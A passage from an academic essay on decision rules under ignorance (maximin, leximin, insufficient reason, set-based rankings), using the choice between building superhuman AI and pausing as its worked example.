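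Maskin gives a different counterexample, a rule that agrees with leximin except that it ranks one worst outcome and two best ones above three middling ones. The rule works for three states, but with six its rankings form a cycle. It would rank two extinctions and four flourishings above one extinction, two flourishings and three stagnations, rank that option above six stagnations, and rank six stagnations above the first option. The rule that adds up fixed values shows the same thing without producing a cycle.

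A defender of leximin need not worry that the four-state table has only three outcomes. The theorem is about all the outcomes a rule could rank, including those that no available option leads to, and people can easily imagine futures between extinction and stagnation. Maskin also proves a version that does not require many levels. It instead uses a weaker form of deletion, which allows a repeated state to be deleted only if no two options ever lead to equally good outcomes, even in different states.

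The weakened axiom excludes the adding rule. An option with one extinction state and two flourishing states shares no outcome with an option that stagnates in all three, so the axiom allows us to delete one of the two flourishing states. Stagnation then has the higher total, 1.2 to 1, which reverses the adding rule's verdict.

Leximin satisfies the weakened axiom. If two options have no outcome in common, their worst outcomes differ and leximin decides by those alone, so copying a state makes no difference. But the axiom never applies when leximin has to break a tie between worst outcomes. Splitting states can therefore still change the choice between building and pausing, since both can end in extinction.

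Maskin derives maximin by keeping ordering, symmetry, ordinality and weak pessimism from the leximin theorem and replacing admissibility and separability with strict dominance, continuity and deletion. Someone who refines maximin to leximin can therefore rank an option higher for saving humanity in one more state and can ignore states that no option affects. But they have to accept that splitting a state, or changing values by an arbitrarily small amount, may change the ranking.

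### The principle of insufficient reason as a theorem

The principle of insufficient reason can be derived from axioms that don't involve probability. In Maskin's statement of Milnor's theorem, the axioms are ordering, strict dominance, symmetry and column linearity. Under column linearity, adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state doesn't change the ranking. Leximin violates this axiom. It ranks (1, 1) above (0, 3), but when 5 is added to both payoffs in the first state, it ranks (5, 3) above (6, 1).

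These axioms lead to equal weights because they require the chooser to rank options by their totals. For example, (0, 4) and (1, 3) have the same total. Column linearity lets us subtract 3 from both options in the second state, leaving (0, 1) and (1, 0), which tie by symmetry. Longer lists with equal totals also tie, because we can put each option's values in ascending order, subtract the smaller value in each state from both options, and repeat until only zeros remain. If one option has a higher total, we can lower it by the same amount in every state until it ties with the other. The original beats this lowered version by strict dominance, so it also beats the other option. The chooser therefore acts as if all states were equally probable. d'Aspremont and Gevers adapt the same argument to people, where it yields utilitarianism, the rule that adds up everyone's wellbeing.

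Maskin's derivation of the principle is closer to the one for leximin. It uses ordering, admissibility, symmetry, separability, continuity and linearity. The printed theorem omits linearity, but the proof relies on it and the summary table at the end of the paper includes it. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, a rule that satisfies ordering, separability and continuity gives each outcome a score and adds the scores across states. Symmetry makes the scoring the same in every state, admissibility makes better outcomes score higher, and linearity makes the scores proportional to the values.

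The omission matters because without linearity the scores could be, for example, the square roots of the values. That rule satisfies all the other axioms but ranks (1, 1), with a total of 2, above (0, 3), with a total of about 1.7, while the principle of insufficient reason ranks (0, 3) higher. Square roots are moderately cautious, giving extra weight to bad states without making them decisive. A steeper penalty is more cautious. If the score is −e^(−ku), where u is the value of an outcome and k is a positive number, then for any finite list of options and a large enough k, the totals rank one option above another whenever leximin does.

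Leximin and the principle of insufficient reason both satisfy ordering, admissibility, symmetry, separability, linearity and weak pessimism. They differ in that leximin satisfies ordinality but violates continuity, while the principle of insufficient reason does the reverse. Given enough levels of outcome, no rule that satisfies ordering, admissibility, symmetry and separability can satisfy both ordinality and continuity, because adding ordinality to those four leaves only leximin and leximax, which both violate continuity.

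In the version of the example where the hazard kills everyone even if humanity builds an aligned AI, building leads to flourishing in one state and pausing leads to stagnation in two. If extinction is worth 0, the principle of insufficient reason selects building whenever flourishing is more than twice as good as stagnation, but leximin selects pausing no matter how good flourishing is.

### Rules for sets and for incomplete rankings

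Barberà and Jackson also characterize maximin, leximin and the protective criterion. They treat these criteria as rankings of options, whereas Maskin's axioms apply to choices from a menu. Other theorems drop the list of states or the requirement that the ranking be complete.

Ben Larbi and colleagues prove a counterpart of the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem for choosers who have no list of states. One of their two axioms requires choices to be consistent between longer and shorter menus. The other requires that, when two options share an outcome, the first rank at least as high as the second if all its remaining outcomes are at least as good as all those of the second. As in the Arrow–Hurwicz theorem, only the best and worst outcomes matter.

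Set-based leximin violates the second axiom. It ranks {extinction, stagnation} above {extinction}, but adding flourishing as a possible outcome of both options reverses the ranking, so that {extinction, flourishing} ranks above {extinction, stagnation, flourishing}.

Pattanaik and Peleg (1984) nonetheless characterize the rule itself in *An axiomatic characterization of the lexicographic maximin extension of an ordering*, using five axioms, or four if no two outcomes are equally good. Under one of these, the Gärdenfors principle, adding an outcome better than all those in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than all of them makes it worse. The principle supports the convention that the longer list ranks higher when the other runs out, since it requires {extinction, flourishing} to rank above {extinction}.

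The protective criterion avoids the conflict between admissibility and deletion by giving up part of ordering. Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, require strict preferences, but not ties, to be transitive. They also require a form of separability, immunity to duplicated states, a strong version of dominance and an axiom about changes of scale. Only three rules satisfy all these conditions, and the protective criterion is one of them. The second is its mirror image, the hazardous criterion, which compares the states in which options reach their best outcomes. The third, the neutral criterion, ranks one option above another only if both the protective and hazardous criteria do.

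In the original example, the hazardous criterion selects building, because building leads to flourishing in two states and pausing in none. The protective criterion selects neither option there, so the neutral criterion also selects neither. If the hazard kills everyone even when humanity builds an aligned AI, the protective criterion selects pausing and the hazardous criterion still selects building, so the neutral criterion again selects neither. Someone who doesn't require a complete ranking can keep both admissibility and deletion, but must then either leave the main question unanswered or answer it according to an attitude to risk.

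### Which axioms are demands of rationality

Admissibility is the axiom most plausibly required by rationality. As Gustafsson argues, an option that is better in one state and no worse in any other has an advantage and no disadvantage. Someone who rejected admissibility could be indifferent to saving humanity in an additional state even if this made no other state worse. The case for requiring a complete ranking is weaker. A well-informed, reasonable person may be unable to rank building and pausing, and the idea of ignorance does not imply that every pair of options can be ranked.

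Symmetry and deletion describe what the chooser knows, so neither is pessimistic in itself. Gustafsson answers the suspicion that symmetry tacitly assumes equal probabilities by arguing that maximin and the Hurwicz criterion satisfy it too, and that acting as if two states were equally probable in one choice does not commit anyone to doing so in others. This answer is less reassuring for leximin. If extinction and survival were the only two outcomes, leximin would rank options by the number of extinction states, exactly as the principle of insufficient reason does. The two rules differ only in how they trade off different degrees of goodness. Anyone who adopts leximin because they refuse to assign probabilities must therefore explain why they are willing to count states.

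Convexity looks like a mild dislike of uncertainty. Mosquera and colleagues interpret it as a willingness to toss a coin between equally good options, which doesn't sound pessimistic. The principle of insufficient reason satisfies convexity, because an option halfway between two that tie has the same total as they do. Convexity leads to maximin only in combination with deletion, which makes everything between the best and worst outcomes irrelevant.

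Weak pessimism is just as mild. Someone who maximizes the average satisfies it, as does almost anyone who has turned down a long shot. Its only role in Maskin's theorem is to rule out leximax, after the other axioms have excluded everything except leximin and leximax. Leximin is severe mainly because of ordinality, which bars the chooser from considering how much they would gain in one state and lose in another. If those amounts can't count, a chooser who is cautious in one trade-off between two states must be cautious in all of them.

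The case for ordinality is that a chooser may have only a ranking of outcomes. The usual way of measuring the gaps between outcomes, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, relies on preferences between lotteries with known probabilities, and Maskin finds it "a bit odd" to base a theory that rejects probabilities on such preferences. But people who have no idea how likely alignment is to be hard can still say whether they would prefer certain stagnation to a fair coin toss between flourishing and extinction. Their answers would measure the gaps, so ordinality would discard something they know. d'Aspremont and Gevers take a similar view of social choice. They think that a planner who can compare how well off people are saves little by refusing to compare gains, and that it would be more natural to allow both. Ordinality is reasonable for someone who has only a ranking, but anyone who can say more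 and still adopts it is choosing to be extreme.

All these proofs also assume that any outcome could occur in any state. They therefore require a ranking of options that nobody could choose, such as one that leads to flourishing if alignment is hard and the hazard comes. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, concedes that this assumption may seem unreasonable in a particular problem but defends it for a theory meant to cover every problem. Someone who only wants to choose between building and pausing could refuse to rank impossible options. The axioms would then be less restrictive, and other rules might satisfy them.

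The table compares six rules for problems with finitely many states and many levels of outcome. It leaves out strict dominance, symmetry, linearity and weak pessimism, which all six satisfy.

| Axiom | Maximin | Leximin | Set-based leximin | MINthenMAX | Protective criterion | Insufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak dominance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
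| Admissibility | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion of repetitious states | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weakened deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separability | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Convexity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Column linearity | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

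## Why small differences between bad outcomes can decide everything

Leximin violates continuity even with only two states. For every positive integer n, it ranks (1/n, 1/n) above (0, 1), because the worst outcome is 1/n rather than 0. As n grows, (1/n, 1/n) approaches (0, 0). But leximin ranks (0, 1) above (0, 0), because (0, 1) dominates (0, 0), so the ranking reverses at the limit.

Maximin avoids the reversal. It also ranks (1/n, 1/n) above (0, 1) for every n, but it ties (0, 0) with (0, 1) because both have a worst outcome of 0. Continuity allows this tie because it only requires that an option that is best at every step still be among the best at the limit.

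The reversal results from repairing maximin. Any rule that agrees with maximin whenever the worst outcomes differ must rank (1/n, 1/n) above (0, 1), and any rule that satisfies admissibility must rank (0, 1) above (0, 0). Because (1/n, 1/n) approaches (0, 0) as n grows, a rule that does both cannot be continuous, so the protective criterion has the same defect as leximin.

The choice between building and pausing can flip in the same way. Suppose a hazard during a pause leaves a few survivors, and their bleak future is worth ε, a number slightly above 0. The row for pausing becomes (ε, 1, ε, 1), while building remains (0, 0, 2, 2). Leximin now selects pausing, however small ε is and however good flourishing would be. If the survivors' future is exactly as bad as extinction, ε is 0 and leximin selects building again.

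### A hundredth of a point against 998 states

A tiny difference can also decide the choice when the options are nowhere near a limit. Suppose there are 1,000 states and two options, modest and generous:

| | One state | Another state | Each of the other 998 states | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0 | 1.01 | 2 | about 2 |
| Generous | 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | about 998 |

Both options end in extinction in one state, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing their second-worst outcomes, and selects the modest option because 1.01 is more than 1.00. Compared with the generous option, the modest one gains 0.01 in one state and loses 998 in each of 998 other states, so the total loss is almost 100 million times the gain. Leximin would still select the modest option if we lowered the 1.01 to 1.0000001, but it would select the generous one if we lowered it to 1.00.

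Maximin and leximin both give absolute priority to the worst outcome. When every option risks extinction, the worst outcomes tie, so maximin can't rank the options. Leximin then compares the next-worst outcomes, and continues until it finds a difference. It prefers the option that does better there, however small the difference and however much better the other option's remaining outcomes are.

### Rawls's table and Harsanyi's flight

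Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book first published in 1971, presents a sequence of tables that he describes as a familiar difficulty for maximin. There is one table for every whole number n:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper row | 0 | n |
| Lower row | 1/n | 1 |

Maximin always selects the lower row. Rawls allows that this may be reasonable when n is fairly small, but says that once n is large enough, it must be irrational not to take the upper row. When n is a million, a chooser who follows maximin gives up 999,999 in state 2 to gain a millionth in state 1.

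Leximin makes the same choices, because the worst outcomes differ. If we add a state in which both rows lead to extinction, maximin ties (0, 0, n) with (0, 1/n, 1), but leximin still makes the same choices because it goes on to compare the second-worst outcomes, 0 and 1/n.

The difficulty comes from ordinality. From n = 2 onwards, the numbers 0, 1/n, 1 and n always come in the same order, so a rule that depends only on their order must rank the rows the same way in every table. Anyone who agrees with Rawls that the right choice changes somewhere in the sequence has to reject ordinality. Requiring continuity would not help, since maximin is continuous and still selects the lower row every time.

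Rawls discusses the table while defending his difference principle against a similar complaint. He admits that it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replies that such cases cannot arise in practice. He argues that in a society with equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity, the prospects of the better-off rise only in ways that also help the worst-off, and competition keeps large inequalities from lasting.

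That reply is about how people's fortunes are linked within one society, and it doesn't carry over to possible states of the world. If alignment is easy, no institution limits how good the future could be based on how bad it would have been if alignment were hard. Many people think a flourishing future would be enormously better than stagnation, so the lopsided payoffs that Rawls excludes from social justice are a serious possibility here.

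The economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin on different grounds in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In his example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that they would have to fly to. The plane might crash, so maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge.

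Harsanyi concludes that maximin violates "an important continuity requirement". He means continuity in probabilities, whereas Milnor's axiom, which maximin satisfies, concerns continuity in the values of outcomes. As the probability of a crash shrinks towards zero, the Chicago job becomes almost as good as an excellent job with no danger, yet maximin rejects it until the probability is exactly zero.

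Harsanyi's example assumes that the traveller has no chance of dying soon from any other cause. Without that assumption, maximin ranks the two jobs equally and leximin breaks the tie. Suppose we add a state in which a heart attack kills the traveller in either city. New York then leads to death in one state and Chicago in two, so leximin selects New York, and Harsanyi's objection applies to leximin as well. If we instead add a fatal street accident that happens only to someone who stays in New York, each job leads to death in one state. Leximin then selects Chicago, because the job there is better.

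A defender of leximin can say that the traveller is not completely ignorant, because everyone knows that plane crashes are rare. This is a good answer to the example, but it limits leximin to cases where the chooser doesn't know how likely the outcomes are. Someone who thinks that one extinction state is far less likely than another cannot use the rule.

### Writing leximin as a sum

Most rules of this kind can be expressed as a score, with the highest-scoring option ranking first. Moulin points out in *Cardinal Welfarism* that leximin cannot be expressed this way if outcomes can take any value on a continuous scale.

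Even with only two states, no function U can give higher scores to exactly the options that leximin ranks higher. For every number x between 0 and 1, leximin ranks (x, 3) above (x, 2), so there would be a gap between their scores. If y is greater than x, leximin ranks (y, 2) above (x, 3), so the gaps for x and y would not overlap. Each gap would contain a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, so each x would have a different fraction. This is impossible because we can arrange all the fractions in a single list, but not all the numbers between 0 and 1.

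Adding up scores can still approximate leximin. If all the values are positive, Moulin gives each value u the score −u^(−q), where q is a positive number, and adds up the scores. As q grows, the ranking converges to leximin. In the 1,000-state example, if we leave out the state in which both options end in extinction, generous still has a slightly higher total when q = 13, but modest has the higher total when q = 14. Someone who used q = 14 would be so cautious that they would take a certain 1.06 over a fair coin toss between 1 and any gain, however large.

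On a scale with finitely many levels, a sum of scores can reproduce leximin exactly. Suppose there are n states and the levels are numbered upwards from 0, the worst. An outcome at level k gets the score −N^(−k), where N is any number greater than n, and each option's scores are added across the states. This is a version of the exponential penalty that approximates leximin for any finite list of options, with a base that is certain to be large enough.

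The proof takes a few steps. Suppose leximin ranks a above b.

1. Sort the outcomes of both options from worst to best, and remove the places before the first difference, since these add the same amount to both totals.
2. At the first difference, b has an outcome at some level k, which subtracts N^(−k) from its total. Its other outcomes can only lower the total further.
3. All the remaining outcomes of a are at level k + 1 or higher. There are at most n of them, so together they subtract at most n × N^(−k−1).
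4. Since n is less than N, this is less than N^(−k), so a has the higher total.

If the sorted lists are identical, the totals are equal.

For the four-state example, let N = 5. Extinction is at level 0 and scores −1, stagnation scores −0.2 and flourishing scores −0.04.

| Option | Extinction states | Stagnation states | Flourishing states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2.08 |
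| Pausing | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2.40 |
| Building, if the hazard kills everyone despite aligned AI | 3 | 0 | 1 | −3.04 |
| Deliberately destroying humanity | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4.00 |

The totals give the same ranking as leximin in both versions of the example.

Dividing every total by four doesn't change the ranking. It turns each total into an expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, with each state having a probability of one quarter. On a finite scale, leximin therefore ranks options exactly as an extremely risk-averse person would if they considered all the states equally probable.

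Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, established a more general connection. They looked for rules that use only rankings but still respect dominance, and found that these rules were special forms of expected utility that generalize leximin and its optimistic counterpart, leximax. The utilities are "big-stepped": each step down the scale matters more than all the smaller steps together. *Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations* describes the same construction as a sum of numbers of different orders of magnitude. In the 1,000-state example, with N = 1,001, the step from 1.00 to 1.01 counts about a million times as much as the step from 2 to 1,000.

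Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018), in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*, extended the result to series of decisions, using related rules that also rank outcomes by how plausible they are. In one of their examples, with only two decisions in a row, six levels become 1, 0.2, 0.001, 10^(−10), 10^(−30) and 10^(−91). They tested the method on randomly generated problems with two to seven decisions. Fewer than 80 per cent of the plans that maximized the computed expected utility were also best under the lexicographic rule, and the share fell as the problems grew longer. In theory the two rules are exactly equivalent, but the numbers had become too small for the computer to handle precisely.

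### How far leximin avoids probabilities

Leximin appeals to people who think nobody can justify a probability for an AI catastrophe, because it uses no probabilities. But it recommends the same choices that someone who had assigned probabilities would make.

Harsanyi describes a test for the hidden probabilities behind people's choices. A person is offered a choice between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Harsanyi argues that anyone who bets on a win is treating its probability as at least one half, whether or not they think in those terms, and that anyone who bets on a loss is treating the probability of a win as at most one half.

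Leximin ties these bets, but if we raise one prize to $100.01, it selects that bet. Someone who was sure that the candidate's chances were exactly equal would choose the same way. But someone with no idea of the chances could reasonably deny that an extra cent settles the matter, so leximin's original tie does not seem to express pure ignorance.

The same doubt applies to the way leximin counts states. With three states, leximin ranks a bet that pays $100 in either of two states above one that pays $100 only in the third. Admissibility doesn't require this preference, because each bet does better than the other in at least one state. Someone completely ignorant of which state will occur also has no obvious reason to prefer the first bet.

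Harsanyi also says that people who follow maximin act as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain. This describes even maximin only loosely, because different options can have their worst outcomes in different states, which cannot all be nearly certain at once. It fits leximin even less well. If the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state, leximin's tie between (0, 1) and (1, 0) requires the two states to be equally probable, so all the pessimism must come from the utilities.

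Leximin and the principle of insufficient reason therefore use the same probabilities on a finite scale. They differ on how much worse the bad outcomes are, or on how much risk to accept.

A defender can correctly answer that ranking options as if one held certain beliefs is different from holding them. Leximin also differs from ordinary expected utility because the value stagnation would need for the two to agree rises with the number of states. If extinction is worth 0 and flourishing 1, then with four states the sum matches leximin only if stagnation is worth more than 3/4, because stagnation in every state has to beat extinction in one state and flourishing in three. With n states it must be worth more than 1 − 1/n, or 0.999 for 1,000 states. Someone who always values stagnation at 0.9 would agree with leximin about every choice with up to nine states, but not about every choice with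 ten.

No fixed set of utilities therefore reproduces leximin for every number of states. This answers the objection that leximin is just a form of expected utility. It also means that the amount of caution depends on how many states the chooser lists, though people rarely think of their fear of extinction as depending on that number.

### Whether small differences mean anything

The best defence of leximin against these examples is that they rely on numbers it doesn't use. If the chooser can only rank the outcomes, the gap between 1.00 and 1.01 is neither small nor large. We can then replace the values 1.00, 1.01, 2 and 1,000 in the 1,000-state example with 1, 900, 901 and 901.5, which keep the same order and are just as accurate. With the new values, modest gains 899 in one state and loses only half a point in each of 998 others, so its total is higher too. Leximin selects modest under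 either set of numbers.

Continuity also rules out less when outcomes are only ranked. If there are finitely many levels, a series of options can converge only by eventually staying the same, so no reversal can occur at the limit. With infinitely many levels, the axiom still rules out some reversals, because a ranking alone can show that outcomes approach extinction. They do if, for any outcome better than extinction, the series eventually stays worse than that outcome. Maskin says that linearity, column linearity and convexity in its usual form make no intuitive sense when outcomes are merely ranked, but he doesn't say this of continuity, and he uses it to derive maximin from rankings alone. The axiom does lose its main attraction, though, which is the idea that a slight change in value should not reverse a choice.

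This defence works only if people can do no more than rank the outcomes near extinction. Suppose a catastrophe leaves a few survivors who cannot rebuild and who die out after a year, a month or a day. If lasting longer is better, then the sooner they die out, the closer the outcome is to immediate extinction, and a day is a short time however we assign numbers to outcomes. Yet leximin ranks certain extinction after a day, or even a minute, above an option that leads to immediate extinction in one state and flourishing in the other.

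Counting all these futures as extinction, at the bottom of the scale, would remove the example, but it requires a cut-off, since a group that survives for ten thousand years has not simply gone extinct. Wherever the cut-off lies, a one-day difference in survival can decide the choice if it puts two outcomes on opposite sides. Treating nearly equal outcomes as equal might reduce this sensitivity, but it creates other problems.

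Leximin looks much better when the survivors can recover. Someone who agrees with Parfit that a nuclear war with survivors is far less bad than one that kills everyone could reasonably prefer the lesser war in both states of the world to extinction in one and peace in the other. But this preference depends on how much worse extinction is than near-extinction, and leximin uses only the ranking of outcomes, not the size of the gaps between them.

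Suppose this person assigns 0 to extinction, 90 to the lesser war and 100 to peace or flourishing. The principle of insufficient reason then agrees with leximin, since (90, 90) has a higher total than (0, 100). If they value one extra day before extinction at 0.001, the principle selects (0, 100) over (0.001, 0.001), while leximin still selects the extra day. To distinguish a future worth saving from a brief delay, they have to consider how much better than extinction each one is. Many people drawn to cautious rules already believe that extinction is vastly worse than other disasters, so they cannot defend leximin by saying that the size of such differences has no meaning.

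## How the description of states and outcomes changes the ranking

Leximin's choice between building and pausing depends on how finely someone divides up the ways things could go. In the four-state table, "alignment is hard" covers every way in which the makers of a superhuman AI might fail to give it the goals they intend. Suppose we replace it with two kinds of failure. In kind A the AI hides its real goals, and in kind B it openly pursues a distorted version of the intended ones. Either could come with or without the hazard, so there are now six states:

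| | Hard A, hazard | Hard A, no hazard | Hard B, hazard | Hard B, no hazard | Easy, hazard | Easy, no hazard | Extinction states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pausing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Sorted from worst to best, the outcomes are (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2) for building and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) for pausing. The lists first differ at the fourth place, where building leads to extinction and pausing leads to stagnation. Leximin therefore selects pausing, although it selected building when there were four states.

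Now suppose we leave "alignment is hard" whole and split the hazard into a pandemic and a nuclear war:

| | Hard, pandemic | Hard, war | Hard, no hazard | Easy, pandemic | Easy, war | Easy, no hazard | Extinction states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pausing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Building now has (0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2) and pausing has (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so leximin selects building.

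These tables describe the same world, with the same danger from AI and the same danger from the hazard. Maskin remarks that there are many ways to describe nature, so many lists of states could apply to the same world. Applying leximin requires choosing one list, and two people who disagree about building superhuman AI could each write an accurate list that supports their own side.

### Why the number of states matters

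The verdict changes because leximin breaks the tie by counting each option's extinction states. To see how the numbers depend on the list, suppose it contains h kinds of hard alignment, e kinds of easy alignment, z kinds of hazard and k kinds of hazard-free future, in every combination. Building leads to extinction whenever alignment is hard, which is h(z + k) states. Pausing leads to extinction whenever a hazard comes, which is z(h + e) states. Both numbers include the hz states where alignment is hard and a hazard comes, so building has more extinction states exactly when

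hk > ze.

If e and k are both 1, as in the tables above, this means that h is greater than z. Leximin selects pausing if the list has more kinds of alignment failure than kinds of hazard, and otherwise selects building. With two of each, there are nine states and each option leads to extinction in six of them, so leximin selects building because flourishing is better than stagnation. With a third kind of alignment failure, building would lead to extinction in nine states and pausing in eight, so leximin would select pausing.

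These numbers are weak evidence of how likely anything is. Researchers who study alignment closely will be able to name many ways it can fail, and the work that identified them may also have made failure less likely. The numbers also depend on whether hazards can happen together. Three hazards give three hazard states if only one can happen at a time, and seven if they can happen in any combination.

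A chooser could try to prevent uneven splitting by requiring that any distinction made in one state be made in all of them. In Denœux's example of the investor, dividing one economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars changed which stock had the highest average. If the investor divides all three scenarios this way, every column appears twice and the ranking of the averages stays the same. The leximin ranking also stays the same, because every count doubles. But the requirement doesn't help with alignment, because the question of how alignment fails only arises in states where it does fail.

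### Dividing and merging outcomes

The list of outcomes can also change the ranking. Suppose AI causes a quick extinction and the hazard a slow one, and that quick extinction is slightly less bad, with a value of 0.01 instead of 0. Suppose also that if humanity builds a misaligned AI and the hazard comes, the hazard kills everyone first. In the four-state table, building then has (0, 0.01, 2, 2) and pausing still has (0, 1, 0, 1). Leximin still selects building, but now because building's second-worst value is 0.01 and pausing's is 0, so the value of flourishing no longer affects the choice.

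The same distinction undoes the reversal in the table with two kinds of alignment failure. Building's sorted list becomes (0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 2, 2), while pausing has (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Leximin now ranks building higher because its third-worst outcome is better, even though building still ends in extinction in four states and pausing in only three. If extinction caused by AI were instead the slightly worse kind, pausing would have the better worst outcome, and maximin would select pausing in all of these tables without a tie-breaker.

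Merging outcomes can also change the ranking. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives might merge stagnation and flourishing into a single outcome worth 1. In the four-state table, both options would then have the sorted list (0, 0, 1, 1), and leximin would rank them equally. The rankings in the six-state tables would stay the same, because the options there differ in their number of extinction states, and that difference decides the ranking before leximin compares any better outcomes. If we instead merge stagnation with extinction, as "humanity never fulfils its promise", pausing has the list (0, 0, 0, 0) and building dominates it.

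We therefore need a principle for deciding when two outcomes are different. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposes that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to home because staying home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular if staying home is a single outcome, but not if staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome.

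Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines attempts to protect requirements of rationality from counterexamples by describing the outcomes in more detail, as Maurice could. Broome worries that anyone could defend any set of preferences this way, however strange. According to Mamou, Broome argues that even the requirement of transitivity rules nothing out unless rationality restricts preferences in some further way.

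Broome's principle gives sensible verdicts about extinction, excluding arbitrary distinctions but not small ones. The day of the week gives nobody a reason to prefer one extinction to another, so that difference doesn't count. Stagnation and flourishing must stay separate, so merging them can't make building and pausing tie under leximin. But it is rational to prefer a quick death to a slow one, so the principle also requires that distinction, which lets a difference of 0.01 decide the ranking. The principle leaves some real disagreements open, such as whether extinction is less bad if AI systems with worthwhile lives survive us, but a ranking that depends on such a question at least depends on something that matters.

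In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Mamou replies to Broome that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the person choosing. This seems a good defence of leximin for outcomes, but it doesn't extend to states. If the verdict changes when we merge stagnation with flourishing, the merged table is at fault because it leaves out something the chooser cares about. The four-state table and both six-state tables capture everything the chooser cares about equally well, yet leximin still gives different verdicts on them.

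### Looking for a privileged list of states

Leximin's ranking would be less arbitrary if one list of states were the right one. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory of expected utility with personal probabilities, distinguished small worlds from the grand world. The grand world includes every distinction that could matter to a person, and a small world simplifies it by grouping many of its states together. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage said it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

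*Making decisions in large worlds* explains the difference between small and large worlds with two proverbs that Savage quoted. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large world there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. The choice between building and pausing belongs to a large world, because nobody can trace the consequences of either option in advance. The list of states may also be incomplete. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* calls this state space uncertainty, and argues that Savage's small worlds cannot represent it.

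A simplified list of states can still be good enough for a particular decision. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which this is true for someone whose awareness of the possibilities grows over time. With probabilities, we can check whether a coarse list agrees with a finer one. If we group ten states into one, the probability of the new state should be the sum of the ten old probabilities. Leximin has no comparable check, since grouping ten extinction states into one removes nine from the count and gives the merged state no extra weight to make up for them.

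Using the finest possible list of states may not settle the ranking. A hazard could strike at any moment, and if each moment is a different state, both options lead to extinction in infinitely many states. We then can't determine by counting which option has more of them. Mosquera and colleagues note that leximin is difficult even to define when there can be infinitely many states.

The coarsest list is more promising. We can merge any two states if each available option has the same outcome in both, and then apply leximin to the merged list. Both six-state tables then reduce to the original four states, and leximin selects building no matter who draws up the list. In effect, this applies Broome's idea to states by distinguishing two states only if some option's outcome differs between them.

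The trouble is that a new option can separate states that used to be copies. Suppose a third proposal is to build a limited AI with an off switch. It is too weak to avert the hazard. If it openly pursues distorted goals (kind B), people notice and switch it off, and stagnation follows. If it hides its goals (kind A), they notice too late. If alignment is easy and no hazard comes, humanity flourishes. The coarsest list for the three options has five states:

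| | Hard, hazard | Hard A, no hazard | Hard B, no hazard | Easy, hazard | Easy, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pausing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limited AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When the limited AI is included as an option, pausing leads to extinction in two states and each of the other options in three, so leximin selects pausing. Without the limited AI, leximin selects building. Opponents of building could therefore change the result in their favor by proposing a limited AI that leximin would not select.

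The rule violates ordering. It had to violate at least one of ordering, symmetry and admissibility, because merging copies makes it immune to splitting, and no rule immune to splitting can satisfy all three.

### Ranking sets of outcomes instead

Set-based leximin avoids the problem by ignoring states. Splitting a state doesn't add a new outcome to any option's set, so building keeps the set {extinction, flourishing} and pausing keeps {extinction, stagnation} in every table where the only change is that states are split.

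Bossert and Slinko (2004), in *Relative uncertainty aversion and additively representable set rankings*, defend rankings of sets by arguing that the number of states leading to an outcome may reflect only an arbitrary subdivision, and that a long list of states may be too complex for anyone to take into account. They don't claim that sets are always the best way to describe a choice, and Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, concede that the approach loses information.

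The lost information can be very important. Suppose a hundred kinds of hazard could end humanity during a pause, and a programme of vaccines and disarmament would make 99 of them harmless. The set of outcomes would still be {extinction, stagnation}, so set-based leximin would rank a pause with the programme no higher than one without it. If the programme also made life slightly poorer, the rule would reject it, which is hard to accept in a rule meant for people who want to avoid disaster.

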